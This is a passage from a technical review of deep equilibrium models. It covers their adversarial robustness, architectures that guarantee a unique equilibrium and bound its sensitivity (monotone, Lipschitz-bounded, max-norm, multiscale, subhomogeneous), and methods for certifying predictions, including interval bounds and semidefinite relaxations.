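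The gains are also inconsistent. With PGD training, the two methods together lowered accuracy under AutoAttack to 3.8 points below the baseline. With TRADES, random states alone lowered it by 0.7 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the penalty in TRADES suits their methods better. That may be right, but in the table random states help most clearly on clean images.

A stable solver doesn't make the model robust, but adversarial training can struggle without one. PGD training was unsteady with a Jacobian penalty weight of 0.4 and gave better robustness with 2.0, while the choice made little difference with TRADES. Weight decay of 0.0005, a common setting for robust conventional networks, made the loss undefined after about 20 epochs. A heavier penalty isn't always enough, since it failed to restore convergence in the earlier models trained with exact gradients.

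### How adaptive were the attacks?

The 2023 evaluation is far more demanding than earlier ones. Each PGD score is the lowest from 144 attacks, which cover every combination of eight starting solver states for the unrolled gradient, one to nine unrolling steps, and two damping factors. Attacks with damping of 0.5 were always stronger than those without damping, whereas the 2022 experiments had found the opposite, so attack settings tuned on one DEQ evidently don't transfer safely to another. The strongest defence kept about 67% accuracy under Square Attack on 1,000 images, well above its accuracy under gradient attacks, so it doesn't show the most obvious sign of gradient masking.

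The test of the input updates is less convincing. A fully adaptive attacker would account for the defence's changes to the image. One established way is to run the defence normally in the forward pass and replace it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. Yang and colleagues decided against this because their defence acts only during the forward solve. That isn't a good reason, since the updates change the input on which the prediction depends, and the attacker's gradient should reflect them.

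In their own transfer experiment, attacks built against the model with input updates reduced its accuracy to 55.18%. Attacks built against the same model without the updates, then applied to the defended version, reduced accuracy to 55.19%. Access to the defence therefore improved the attack by only 0.01 points. This result doesn't show whether the updates have no weakness to exploit or the attacks failed to exploit one.

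The second possibility is worth testing because the defence makes predictions more confident without access to the correct class, which may be a weakness. An attacker could look for perturbations that produce a confident wrong prediction, which the updates would then reinforce. Nearly a quarter of attacked images already had entropy no higher than their clean versions, although none of the attacks was designed to keep entropy low.

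The results of AutoAttack's adaptive version of PGD are another reason for caution. Against the best model, it lowered accuracy to 53.29% with one gradient setting, but only to 56.75% with one fewer unrolling step, which is weaker than plain PGD with the same gradient. Since such a small change moved accuracy by more than three points, the attack may well have stronger variants that nobody has tried.

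The defence also slows prediction, from 94.9 to 11.7 images per second with the settings in the table. The model trained with TRADES and random states gained 4.1 points under PGD and 1.9 under AutoAttack from the defence. Random-state training adds no computation to prediction, and its robustness is easier to test because the deployed model is an ordinary DEQ, with no extra procedure that an attack might fail to account for.

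## Architectures that guarantee an equilibrium and bound its sensitivity

A Jacobian penalty acts only on the training inputs, but constraints on the weights can rule out singular points for every input. Most of the constructions below concern the layer

z = σ(Wz + Ux + b)

where W feeds the state back, U feeds in the input and b is a constant vector. The activation σ acts on each coordinate separately. It never decreases, and its slope is at most 1, as with ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid.

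The state Jacobian of this layer is J = DW, where D is a diagonal matrix of activation slopes between 0 and 1. The input and the state can change D but not W, so if I − DW is invertible for every such D, no input can produce a singular point.

### The earlier condition of El Ghaoui and colleagues

Jafarpour and colleagues summarise an early condition of this kind from *Implicit Deep Learning*, by El Ghaoui, Gu and colleagues. It uses |W|, the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. If the largest eigenvalue of |W| is below 1, the layer has exactly one equilibrium for every input, and plain iteration finds it. This is because the activation cannot increase differences, so two states that differ by Δ will differ by at most |W||Δ| in each coordinate after one step, and repeated multiplication by |W| shrinks any vector to zero. For training, El Ghaoui and colleagues use a stricter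 but simpler rule, which requires the absolute values in each row of W to sum to less than 1.

The condition ignores signs, so it restricts negative feedback as much as positive feedback. In the one-variable layer z = tanh(wz + x), it requires w to be between −1 and 1. But every negative w gives a unique equilibrium, because the right-hand side then falls as z rises and equals z at only one point.

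### Monotone DEQs

Winston and Kolter (2020), in *Monotone operator equilibrium networks*, replaced this with a condition that takes signs into account. They require a margin m > 0 such that

vᵀ(I − W)v ≥ m‖v‖² for every vector v

In the one-variable layer, this condition becomes w ≤ 1 − m, which allows any amount of negative feedback. It also rules out folds, which appear in that layer only when w exceeds 1.

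To keep the condition true throughout training, Winston and Kolter train two unconstrained square matrices, A and B, and compute

W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ

(This B is not the input derivative of earlier sections.) Substituting W gives

vᵀ(I − W)v = m‖v‖² + ‖Av‖²

because vᵀBv and vᵀBᵀv are the same number and cancel. The margin therefore holds for any A and B. Conversely, every W with margin m has this form. The symmetric part of I − W, minus mI, has no negative eigenvalues and so equals AᵀA for some A, and B − Bᵀ can represent any antisymmetric remainder.

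The margin rules out singular points. Suppose v = DWv for some non-zero v and some slopes dᵢ between 0 and 1. In each coordinate, either vᵢ = 0 or (Wv)ᵢ = vᵢ/dᵢ, so vᵢ(Wv)ᵢ ≥ vᵢ². Adding the coordinates gives vᵀWv ≥ ‖v‖², which contradicts the margin. The argument also covers the kinks of ReLU, where the earlier requirement was that every weighted average of the two values of K be invertible, because each such average also has the form I − DW with slopes between 0 and 1.

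### Why the equilibrium moves by at most ‖U‖/m

The margin also limits how far the equilibrium can move. Let z₁ and z₂ be equilibria for the inputs x₁ and x₂, and write Δz and Δx for the differences. The arguments of the activation differ by Δv = WΔz + UΔx. Since σ never decreases and has slope at most 1, each coordinate satisfies

(Δzᵢ)² ≤ Δzᵢ Δvᵢ

Add the coordinates and substitute for Δv:

‖Δz‖² ≤ ΔzᵀWΔz + ΔzᵀUΔx

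Move the term with W to the left. The margin bounds the left side from below, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the right side from above:

m‖Δz‖² ≤ Δzᵀ(I − W)Δz ≤ ‖Δz‖ ‖U‖₂ ‖Δx‖

Dividing by m‖Δz‖ gives

‖Δz‖ ≤ (‖U‖₂/m) ‖Δx‖

If the two inputs are equal, the right side is zero, so there cannot be two different equilibria.

Pabbaraju, Winston and Kolter (2021), in *Estimating Lipschitz constants of monotone deep equilibrium models*, proved this bound differently, by comparing the solver's steps for the two inputs. They also bounded the effect of changing the weights and found both bounds small compared with those for similar ordinary networks. Multiplying the first bound by the norm of the readout matrix extends it to the class scores.

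In the one-variable layer, the bound is 1/(1 − w), which equals the true slope at x = 0, even for negative w. But a small margin m permits a very sensitive model. Jafarpour and colleagues trained a monotone DEQ on handwritten digits with m = 0.05, which gives a bound of 20‖U‖₂.

Rounding the stored weights can also eliminate a small margin, because changing W by a matrix E can reduce the margin by as much as ‖E‖₂. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) studies models with rounded weights.

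The same proof bounds the error when a solver stops early. If the solver returns a state with residual r, applying the layer once more gives a state within ‖W‖₂‖r‖/m of the equilibrium.

### Solvers for monotone DEQs

Plain iteration can fail to converge even when the equilibrium is unique, as the cycling example with w = −1.5 showed. Winston and Kolter instead use operator splitting, which alternates between a step for the linear part of the equation and a step for the activation.

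The simpler method is forward-backward splitting. For ReLU it is

zₖ₊₁ = σ((1 − α)zₖ + α(Wzₖ + Ux + b))

This step resembles damped iteration, but it averages inside the activation. Let L = ‖I − W‖₂. The part inside the activation multiplies the squared distance between two states by at most 1 − 2αm + α²L², which is below 1 when α < 2m/L². ReLU cannot increase the distance, so the step is a contraction and has exactly one fixed point. For ReLU, the fixed points of this step are the equilibria of the original layer, so an equilibrium exists. Other activations need an adjusted form when α differs from 1, which for tanh requires solving a scalar equation in each coordinate.

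Peaceman–Rachford splitting converges for any positive α. It first computes V = (I + α(I − W))⁻¹ and then repeats four steps with an auxiliary vector u:

1. s = 2z − u
2. t = V(s + α(Ux + b))
3. u = 2t − s
4. z = σ(u), with the activation adjusted for α

(One displayed equation in the paper has a minus sign in the second step, but the algorithm listing is correct.)

Peaceman–Rachford splitting can be much faster than forward-backward splitting. For the earlier matrix W = [[0.9, −2], [2, 0.9]], which has margin 0.1, forward-backward splitting may need about 5,500 steps to reduce the error a thousandfold, as many as damped iteration. Peaceman–Rachford splitting is guaranteed to do so within about 140.

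For a dense W, the work of computing the matrix inverse grows with the cube of the number of state variables, although the same inverse can be reused for every iteration, every input in a batch and the backward pass. For convolutions, Winston and Kolter computed the inverse with the fast Fourier transform, which made each step two to three times slower than an ordinary convolution. Convergence also slowed as training went on because L increased.

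Their largest model, which had a million parameters and used several image resolutions, reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 16 hours of training on one GPU. When they trained smaller DEQs of the same structure with Broyden's method, every model diverged within a few epochs, even with 300 iterations per solve. This happened both with unconstrained weights and with the monotone parameterisation, so a model with a guaranteed equilibrium still needs a solver that is guaranteed to find it.

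### Bounding the output directly

The bound ‖C‖‖U‖/m on the scores, where C is the readout matrix, multiplies separate worst cases that may never occur together. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020) avoid this in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks* by choosing a Lipschitz bound γ for the whole map from input to output and parameterizing the weights so that the map always satisfies it.

They use the fact that (Δzᵢ)² ≤ Δzᵢ Δvᵢ holds for each coordinate separately, so the coordinates can have different positive weights λᵢ. Put these weights in a diagonal matrix Λ. The network has a unique equilibrium and a Lipschitz constant of at most γ if some Λ makes the matrix

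2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ − (CᵀC + ΛUUᵀΛ)/γ

positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are above zero. The proof of the Lipschitz bound follows the earlier one. The weighted sum over coordinates gives

Δzᵀ(2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ)Δz ≤ 2ΔzᵀΛUΔx ≤ ‖UᵀΛΔz‖²/γ + γ‖Δx‖²

The matrix condition implies that the left side is at least (‖CΔz‖² + ‖UᵀΛΔz‖²)/γ. The terms with UᵀΛΔz cancel, and since CΔz is the change in output Δy, this gives ‖Δy‖ ≤ γ‖Δx‖.

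Without the term divided by γ, the condition still guarantees a unique equilibrium, and it permits more matrices than the monotone condition. For example, the earlier matrix [[0.9, 1], [0, 0.9]] has no positive margin but satisfies the weighted condition if the second coordinate's weight is more than 25 times the first. The equilibrium can still be very sensitive, since the gain can reach about 101 with this matrix.

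For ReLU networks, the weights λᵢ do not expand the set of functions the model can represent. Rescaling each state variable by √λᵢ, with matching changes to U, b and C, turns any network that meets the weighted condition into a monotone DEQ with the same output. The weights can still give a smaller bound or make training easier.

Revay and colleagues first prove that an equilibrium exists by treating the layer as the minimum of a convex function, which is valid only if ΛW is symmetric. Their second proof covers the general case by showing that the equilibrium is the rest point of a differential equation whose solutions all converge.

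To avoid checking the condition during training, they construct W so that it always holds:

W = I − Λ⁻¹((CᵀC + ΛUUᵀΛ)/(2γ) + VᵀV + εI + S)

Here V is any square matrix, S is any matrix with Sᵀ = −S, and ε is a small positive number. Gradient descent can then train V, S, U, C and the logarithms of the weights in Λ without constraints. An epoch took 14.8 seconds, compared with 16.1 for an unconstrained DEQ. An earlier method that imposed a similar inequality on ordinary networks made training almost 50 times slower.

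Revay and colleagues tested how tight the limits were by searching for pairs of inputs with the largest ratio of output change to input change. The table shows results for fully connected networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

| Model | Guaranteed limit | Largest measured ratio | Clean error | Error under ℓ2 attack of size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained DEQ | none | 239 | 2.08% | 48.75% |
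| Monotone DEQ | not reported | 7.75 | 2.04% | 55.8% |
| γ = 5 | 5 | 2.91 | 1.81% | 46.4% |
| γ = 1 | 1 | 0.865 | 2.36% | 19.4% |
| γ = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.184 | 7.41% | 14.4% |

Across the MNIST settings, the measured ratio was 58% to 93% of the guaranteed limit. The search can miss the worst pair, so the true constant lies between the measured ratio and the limit. In a convolutional network on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the measured ratio was only 40% of the limit. Revay and colleagues suggest that a more restrictive choice of Λ caused this larger gap.

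The unconstrained DEQ had a measured ratio about 30 times that of the monotone DEQ, yet it made fewer errors under attack. A Lipschitz constant is determined by the worst pair of inputs anywhere, which may be far from any test image. The attack was also weak because it used a version of the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single gradient step. A stronger attack could raise any of the error rates in the last column.

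### Why pixel-wise attacks call for another norm

A small ℓ2 constant doesn't rule out a large response to tiny changes in every pixel. Consider two state variables that receive a 3,072-value image. The first takes a single value with weight 1, and the second adds up all the values with weight 1/55.4 each. Both weight vectors have ℓ2 length 1, so a bound based on the ℓ2 norm of the weights is the same for both. But if an attacker raises every value by 8/255, the first variable's input rises by 0.03 and the second's by 1.74.

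Jafarpour and colleagues therefore work in the ℓ∞ norm, also called the max norm. In its simplest form, their condition requires every row of W to satisfy

wᵢᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ |wᵢⱼ| < 1

The largest of these row values is the matrix measure μ of W. The diagonal entry keeps its sign, so a variable may have any amount of negative feedback on itself. A more general version gives each coordinate its own scale.

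The resulting bound has a short proof. Let i be the coordinate of the equilibrium that moves furthest when the input changes, and suppose it moves up by M. The activation's slope is at most 1, so its argument must rise by at least M. No other coordinate moves by more than M, so the argument can rise by at most μM + ‖U‖∞‖Δx‖∞, where ‖U‖∞ is the largest row sum of absolute values in U. Combining the two inequalities gives

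M ≤ ‖U‖∞/(1 − μ) · ‖Δx‖∞

Jafarpour and colleagues replace a negative μ with zero in their bound, but this argument doesn't require that. For w = −1.5, keeping the negative μ lowers the bound from 1 to 0.4, which is the true maximum slope.

Training builds W from any square matrix T by subtracting each row's sum of absolute values from that row's diagonal entry, then adding a constant below 1 to every diagonal entry, so W always meets the condition. Damped iteration then converges without a matrix inverse if the damping factor τ is at most 1/(1 + a), where a is the absolute value of the most negative diagonal entry of W, or zero if no diagonal entry is negative.

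On MNIST, the max-norm network reached 97.7% accuracy, compared with 97.6% for a monotone DEQ and 97.2% for the model of El Ghaoui and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, it needed twice as many iterations as the monotone DEQ, but an epoch took only 75 seconds instead of 102 because each iteration took less time. It also remained more accurate under pixel-wise PGD. Penalizing its Lipschitz bound reduced that bound by a factor of about 100 on MNIST.

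The max-norm condition for guaranteeing an equilibrium is stricter than the weighted condition of Revay and colleagues. By a standard property of diagonally dominant matrices, every W that meets it also meets theirs for some Λ. The converse fails for W = [[0, −2], [2, 0]], which has margin 1 but violates the max-norm condition at every scaling. The max norm's advantage is its bound on sensitivity. Another option is to train a monotone DEQ and bound its sensitivity afterwards. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (2021) does this for any ℓq norm by solving polynomial optimisation problems.

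### Making a multiscale DEQ contract

These theorems cover a single matrix followed by an activation, but practical image DEQs combine many operations in each layer. In *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*, Sato and Iiduka redesign such a layer so they can bound the Lipschitz constant of every operation with respect to the state. Multiplying the constants of successive blocks gives a bound L for the whole layer.

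They change the following operations:

- **Normalisation.** The usual kind divides by the standard deviation, which can be tiny, so its Lipschitz constant can exceed 300. The new version only subtracts the mean.
- **Residual connections.** A sum z + g(z) has a constant of up to one plus that of g. A weighted average of z and g(z) can have a smaller one.
- **Convolutions.** After each training step, Sato and Iiduka scale the weights back if their spectral norm exceeds a chosen value.
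- **Activation.** They reduce the slope of ReLU from 1 to a chosen a.
- **Mixing of resolutions.** Copying a coarse feature map to a finer grid can multiply distances by up to 8, so distant resolutions receive smaller weights.

If L is below 1, plain iteration converges in the forward pass. It also converges in the backward pass, because each step there multiplies the error by the transpose of J, whose norm is at most L.

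In the experiments they varied only a. The table compares the results on CIFAR-10 with the original model and with Jacobian regularisation.

| Model | Accuracy | Training speed | Forward evaluations in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original multiscale DEQ | 93.23% | 1× | 18.0 |
| With Jacobian regularisation | 91.86% | 2.22× | 7.0 |
| L = 14.43 | 93.73% | 1.28× | 15.5 |
| L = 1.0 | 91.44% | 3.33× | 4.8 |
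| L = 0.03 | 90.47% | 4.75× | 2.0 |

The 4.75-fold speed-up comes with a 2.8-point drop in accuracy, and this model is the only one of the three new models in the table with guaranteed convergence. With L = 0.03, one evaluation starting from zero removes at least 97% of the distance to the equilibrium, so the network behaves almost like an ordinary single-pass network.

The bound is probably very loose at larger values of L. Removing the L = 1.0 model's limit on its convolutions meant the theory no longer applied, but accuracy rose to 91.94% and training became slightly faster. However, restoring the usual normalisation made the solver hit its cap again.

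The design limits the layer's slope in z but not in x, so it does not bound the response to the input.

### Starting from a trained feed-forward network

Researchers later looked for better ways to train Lipschitz-bounded networks. Havens, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models*, showed that monotone DEQs and several kinds of feed-forward layer with a fixed Lipschitz constant are special cases of Revay and colleagues' parameterisation.

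The conversion has to preserve the Lipschitz bound. Revay and colleagues noted that any monotone DEQ satisfies their condition for a large enough γ, but this γ can be far larger than ‖U‖₂/m. Havens and colleagues allow the smallest eigenvalue in the matrix condition to be zero. This weaker condition still implies the Lipschitz bound, provided a separate argument shows that a unique equilibrium exists. With Λ = I/‖U‖₂ and C = I, the weaker condition holds for γ = ‖U‖₂/m, which gives a second proof of the earlier bound.

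This means one can train a feed-forward network, rewrite it exactly as a DEQ and continue training. Havens and colleagues did this with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The last column gives the share of test images that are classified correctly and that the Lipschitz constant guarantees will stay so under any ℓ2 change of up to 36/255.

| Data | Model | Clean accuracy | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
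| CIFAR-10 | DEQ from random weights | 45.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Feed-forward network | 65.4% | 55.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | DEQ started from that network | 65.5% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | DEQ from random weights | 29.2% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Feed-forward network | 39.8% | 28.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | DEQ started from that network | 40.3% | 29.1% |

Almost all of the improvement over the first DEQ comes from the feed-forward network. Turning it into a DEQ and training for 40 more epochs adds less than a point, and the table has no feed-forward network with the same extra training. On CIFAR-10, however, this gain grows to 1.7 points for larger perturbations.

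### Subhomogeneous DEQs

Sittoni and Tudisco (2024), in *Subhomogeneous Deep Equilibrium Models*, try to guarantee a unique equilibrium without restricting W at all. They consider layers F whose states are always positive and measure distance by the largest difference between the logarithms of two states' coordinates. Their condition is

|Mz| ≤ μF(z), with μ < 1

for every positive state z, where M is the derivative of F at z and the inequality applies to each coordinate. They conclude that F is a contraction with factor μ in the logarithmic distance. One of their layers is

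z = tanh(Wz) + y + 1.2

where y is a non-negative function of the input. The constant 1.2 makes the condition hold for every W.

The conclusion is wrong for weights of mixed sign. Take W = [[1, −1], [−1, 1]] and let both entries of y be 0.3. Subtracting the two equations gives d = 2 tanh(d) for the difference d = z₁ − z₂, which has the solutions 0 and ±1.915. The layer therefore has three positive equilibria: (1.5, 1.5), (2.46, 0.54) and (0.54, 2.46). If the entries of y differ by x, the equation becomes d = 2 tanh(d) + x. Substituting d = 2z + x gives the folded layer z = tanh(2z + x), so this DEQ also has folds at x = ±0.533.

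The logarithmic contraction requires the stronger condition |M||z| ≤ μF(z), under which positive and negative contributions can't cancel. Sittoni and Tudisco also define this condition, and the two conditions are equivalent when every entry of W is non-negative. Their theorem is sound in that case, but their image classifiers used unrestricted weights.

One of these DEQs had a test error of 70.2% on TinyImageNet, compared with 85.5% for a monotone DEQ and 73.8% for an ordinary convolutional network. On CIFAR-10 the monotone DEQ did better, with an error of 24.4% compared with about 28% for the new models. According to *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*, in the same year Gabor and colleagues proposed the positive concave DEQ, another design with a unique equilibrium.

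### The families compared

| Family | Condition | Norm | Bound per unit input | Solver guarantee | Largest task | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Ghaoui and colleagues | Largest eigenvalue of \|W\| below 1 | Max | ‖U‖∞/(1 − ‖W‖∞) under the row-sum rule | Plain iteration | MNIST | 0.5 points against max-norm network |
| Monotone | Margin m > 0 | ℓ2 | ‖U‖₂/m for the state | Forward-backward with small steps, Peaceman–Rachford with any | CIFAR-10 | Unknown, as matching unconstrained DEQs diverged |
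| Lipschitz-bounded | Matrix inequality with Λ and γ | ℓ2 | γ for the output | The same splitting methods, in a weighted norm | CIFAR-100 | 0.3 points on MNIST at γ = 1, 3.3 on SVHN at γ = 2 |
| Max-norm | μ < 1 | Max | ‖U‖∞/(1 − μ) for the state | Damped iteration | CIFAR-10 | None against monotone DEQ on MNIST |
| Lipschitz multiscale | L < 1 | ℓ2 | None | Plain iteration, both passes | CIFAR-10 | 2.8 points at L = 0.03 |
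| Subhomogeneous | \|M\|\|z\| ≤ μF(z), μ < 1 | Logarithmic | None given | Plain iteration | TinyImageNet, without the strong condition | Mixed |

The MNIST figures for El Ghaoui et al. come from experiments by Jafarpour et al. The drawbacks of Lipschitz-bounded networks are relative to monotone DEQs.

### Do the constraints exclude useful models?

Guaranteeing a unique equilibrium does not rule out any feed-forward network with these activations. Such a network can be written as a DEQ by collecting the units of all its layers into one long state. Each layer feeds only later ones, so W has non-zero entries only below its diagonal. The weighted condition of Revay and colleagues then holds if the entries of Λ fall quickly enough from layer to layer. The condition does rule out feedback strong enough to create several equilibria. It also rules out some harmless feedback, because it is sufficient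 but not necessary for a unique equilibrium.

A limit on sensitivity is more restrictive, since it excludes every function steeper than the limit. On MNIST, lowering the limit γ from 1 to 0.2 tripled the clean error. But poor accuracy under such a limit can also result from training. With the same Lipschitz constant of 1, the CIFAR-10 model of Havens and colleagues reached 45.1% accuracy when training started from random weights and 65.5% when it started from a trained network, so at least 20 points of the first model's shortfall were due to training rather than the constraint.

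How a limit is enforced can also reduce accuracy. *Memory-efficient model-based deep learning with convergence and robustness guarantees* (2022) describes this problem for a learned denoiser inside a monotone model. Limiting the spectral norm of each layer guarantees the overall limit, but the product of the norms usually overestimates the network's true Lipschitz constant, so the network is more restricted than necessary. The paper instead proposes estimating the constant by searching for the worst input, then penalising the estimate. This gives the network more freedom, but the search can miss the worst input, so the strict guarantee is lost.

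Letting W depend on the input is another way to regain flexibility, as in the model of Gokhale and colleagues described earlier. That model outperformed a monotone DEQ with fixed weights on CIFAR-10.

Scaling these architectures remains the harder problem. Peaceman–Rachford splitting needs a matrix inverse, and the conversion Havens and colleagues used turns 3 × 3 convolution kernels into kernels as large as the image, which kept them from training on TinyImageNet. Forward-backward splitting and the max-norm method avoid the inverse but may need many more iterations.

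The proofs also depend on the form of the layer. Attention multiplies functions of the state together, so its slope can grow with the size of the state, and no fixed matrix W describes the feedback. As a result, none of these guarantees apply to the transformer-based DEQs of Bai and colleagues.

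## Certifying a prediction for every input in a small region

A certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a stated distance of a given one. Surviving an attack is weaker evidence because it only shows that one search found no counterexample. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

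The number of inputs certified as robust can be far lower than the number that survive an attack. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*, by Chen, Magron and colleagues, tested a monotone DEQ on 100 handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.05 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Their best method certified 24 digits, while 82 survived PGD. For the 58 digits that survived PGD but were not certified, it is unknown whether an adversarial example exists.

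### Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant

The simplest certificate needs only a Lipschitz constant L for the map from input to class scores, in the ℓ2 norm. If the input changes by δ, the vector of scores moves by at most L‖δ‖. The correct class's lead over a rival is the difference of two scores, so it changes by at most √2 times as much. The prediction is therefore safe up to the radius

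lead/(√2 L)

If L = 1 and the predicted class leads the next-highest class by 0.5, the certified radius is 0.354. To certify the radius of 36/255 that Havens and colleagues used, the lead must exceed 0.20.

Chen and colleagues divide by 2L instead, which gives a radius of only 0.25 in this example. The factor of 2 is right for the max norm, where one score can fall by the full amount while the other rises by the same amount. In the ℓ2 norm, it makes the radius 29% smaller than necessary.

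A small network from Müller, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, is useful for comparing methods. It has two inputs and two state variables:

z₁ = ReLU(0.5z₁ − 0.1z₂ + 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂)

z₂ = ReLU(0.1z₁ + 0.5z₂ − 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂)

The model predicts class 1 if z₁ − z₂ is positive and class 0 otherwise. At x = (0.2, 0.5), the equilibrium is (0.123, 0.085), so z₁ − z₂ is 0.0385 and the model predicts class 1. The task is to prove that the prediction stays the same when each coordinate of x changes by up to 0.05.

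This is a monotone DEQ with margin 0.5, and its input matrix has norm 0.141. The state therefore moves by at most 0.283 per unit of change in the input, and the lead changes by at most 0.4. The lead is 0.0385, so the certified radius is 0.0385/0.4 = 0.096. The corners of the permitted square are 0.071 away, so the prediction is certified for the whole square.

Tiny changes to every pixel add up to a large ℓ2 distance, so the same approach quickly becomes useless against pixel-wise attacks as the number of pixels grows. In the digit network of Chen and colleagues, the monotone bound on the scores was 4.8 in the ℓ2 norm but about 820 after conversion to the max norm.

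### Bounds that solve their own equation

Interval methods compute a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. In an ordinary network, interval bound propagation computes these limits layer by layer. Each new lower limit uses the previous layer's lower limits where the weights are positive and its upper limits where they are negative. A DEQ has no last layer, so the limits themselves have to satisfy a fixed-point equation.

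Wei and Kolter (2022) use this idea to build a monotone DEQ layer in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation*. They restrict the weights so that the equation for the limits always has exactly one solution.

With one state variable and positive feedback, the limits are exact. For z = tanh(0.9z + x) with x between 0.09 and 0.11, the lower limit l and upper limit u solve

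l = tanh(0.9l + 0.09) and u = tanh(0.9u + 0.11)

These are the equilibria at the two ends of the input range, 0.478 and 0.524.

Negative feedback breaks the plain method. For z = tanh(−1.5z + x) with x between −0.01 and 0.01, the usual rule swaps the limits:

l = tanh(−1.5u − 0.01) and u = tanh(−1.5l + 0.01)

The solution is the interval from −0.86 to 0.86, although the true equilibria lie between −0.004 and 0.004. The rule allows the z on the right to take any value in the interval, even though it is the same z as on the left.

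*Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks* (Jafarpour, Abate and colleagues, 2021) fixes this problem with a mixed monotone method. A variable's feedback on itself uses the lower limit in the lower-limit equation and the upper limit in the upper-limit equation, whatever the sign of its weight. Only negative weights between different variables swap the limits. The equations become l = tanh(−1.5l − 0.01) and u = tanh(−1.5u + 0.01), and the limits are exact again.

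For a whole network, this gives an embedded network with two states for each original one, a lower limit and an upper limit. Jafarpour and colleagues proved that the embedded network has a unique equilibrium whenever the original weights satisfy the max-norm condition μ < 1, and that damped iteration finds it. Certifying one region therefore takes about as much work as solving a DEQ twice the size.

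The limits are valid even if the solver stops before converging, provided that the starting box contains every possible equilibrium and the damping factor τ is small enough. For tanh, the box from −1 to 1 contains every equilibrium, and for the layer with weight −1.5, τ can be at most 0.4. Each step then keeps every equilibrium inside the box. If the box instead starts as a single point at zero, the limits aren't guaranteed to be valid when the solver stops early.

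### When the boxes become loose

A box records the range of each variable but not how the variables move together. Take

z₁ = ReLU(x − 0.9z₂) and z₂ = ReLU(0.9z₁)

with x between 1.9 and 2.1. Substituting the second equation into the first gives z₁ = x/1.81, so z₁ lies between 1.05 and 1.16. The interval equations give 0.58 to 1.63, which is 9.5 times as wide. A rise in z₁ raises z₂, which pushes z₁ back down, but the interval calculation lets z₂ take its worst value independently.

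With a coupling of 1 instead of 0.9, the true range is 0.95 to 1.05, but the box grows to span 0 to 2.1. This network has a monotone margin of 1, so its equilibrium is not sensitive, and the box is loose only because of the method used to compute it.

The interval proof loses precision again at the readout, because its box of possible values includes the corner with the lowest z₁ and the highest z₂, which no permitted input produces. In the network of Müller and colleagues, the interval limits are 0.098 to 0.148 for z₁ and 0.060 to 0.110 for z₂. The smallest lead in this box is −0.012, so the proof fails where the margin certificate succeeded. It would fail even with the exact range of each variable, because the smallest lead in the box would then be zero.

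Because output boxes can be conservative for classification, Jafarpour and colleagues introduced a variable that tracks the difference between two class scores. This helps when both scores depend on the same state. For example, if z lies between 1 and 2, the scores 2z and z + 0.5 have overlapping ranges, but their difference, z − 0.5, is positive. In their tests on a max-norm DEQ trained on handwritten digits, the method certified substantially more than either Lipschitz bounds or ordinary interval propagation.

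### Training a model to have tight intervals

Certified training finds weights that keep the intervals tight enough for the simple proof to work. For each training image, it computes the interval limits on the class scores, takes the lowest score for the correct class and the highest for every other class, and minimises the loss on these worst-case scores.

Deep networks are harder to certify because the intervals tend to widen at each layer. According to *CerDEQ* (2022), explicit networks need many layers to be expressive, but those layers make certified training harder. A DEQ might avoid this conflict because its interval bounds are the solution to one equation, instead of widening through many layers.

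*CerDEQ* (Li, Wang and Lin, 2022) trained DEQs this way, using a second, adjoint DEQ to approximate the output bounds and weight orthogonalisation to stabilise training. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel, the certified accuracy was 35.28% (a certified error of 64.72%). An interval-trained feed-forward network in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* (Gowal, 2019) had reached 32.04% at the same limit.

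The three-point gain is modest, and it may not come from architecture alone, since the two papers are three years apart and differ in other ways. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, CerDEQ certified only 5.55% of images. The strongest adversarially trained DEQ described earlier kept 51.50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, but its robustness is not proven. Because the two models are different, the 16-point gap between them on CIFAR-10 reflects loose bounds, accuracy lost to certified training and possibly weaknesses in the attack.

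### Semidefinite programming

Chen and colleagues keep the relations between variables that a box discards. Their starting point is that y = ReLU(v) holds exactly when

y(y − v) = 0, y ≥ v and y ≥ 0

The equilibrium condition therefore becomes a set of quadratic equations and linear inequalities in x and z. Certifying a prediction means finding the largest lead a rival class can have over the correct class, subject to these constraints and the limit on x. If this maximum is negative for every rival, no input within the limit can change the prediction.

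Products preserve the cancellation that intervals miss. In the last two-variable example, the quadratic equations are

z₁² = xz₁ − 0.9z₁z₂ and z₂² = 0.9z₁z₂

Adding them cancels the z₁z₂ terms and leaves z₁² + z₂² = xz₁. Since z₂ is at least 0.9z₁, we get z₁ ≤ x/1.81, which is the exact upper limit.

The full problem is not convex, so finding its true maximum can be intractable. Chen and colleagues relax it by replacing every product of two variables with a new variable. They arrange these new variables in a matrix and require only that it have no negative eigenvalues. A matrix of true products would also have rank one, but dropping that requirement turns the problem into a semidefinite program, which standard solvers can handle. The relaxed maximum is never below the true maximum, so a negative value is still a proof. In the two-variable example, the relaxation gives the exact limit.

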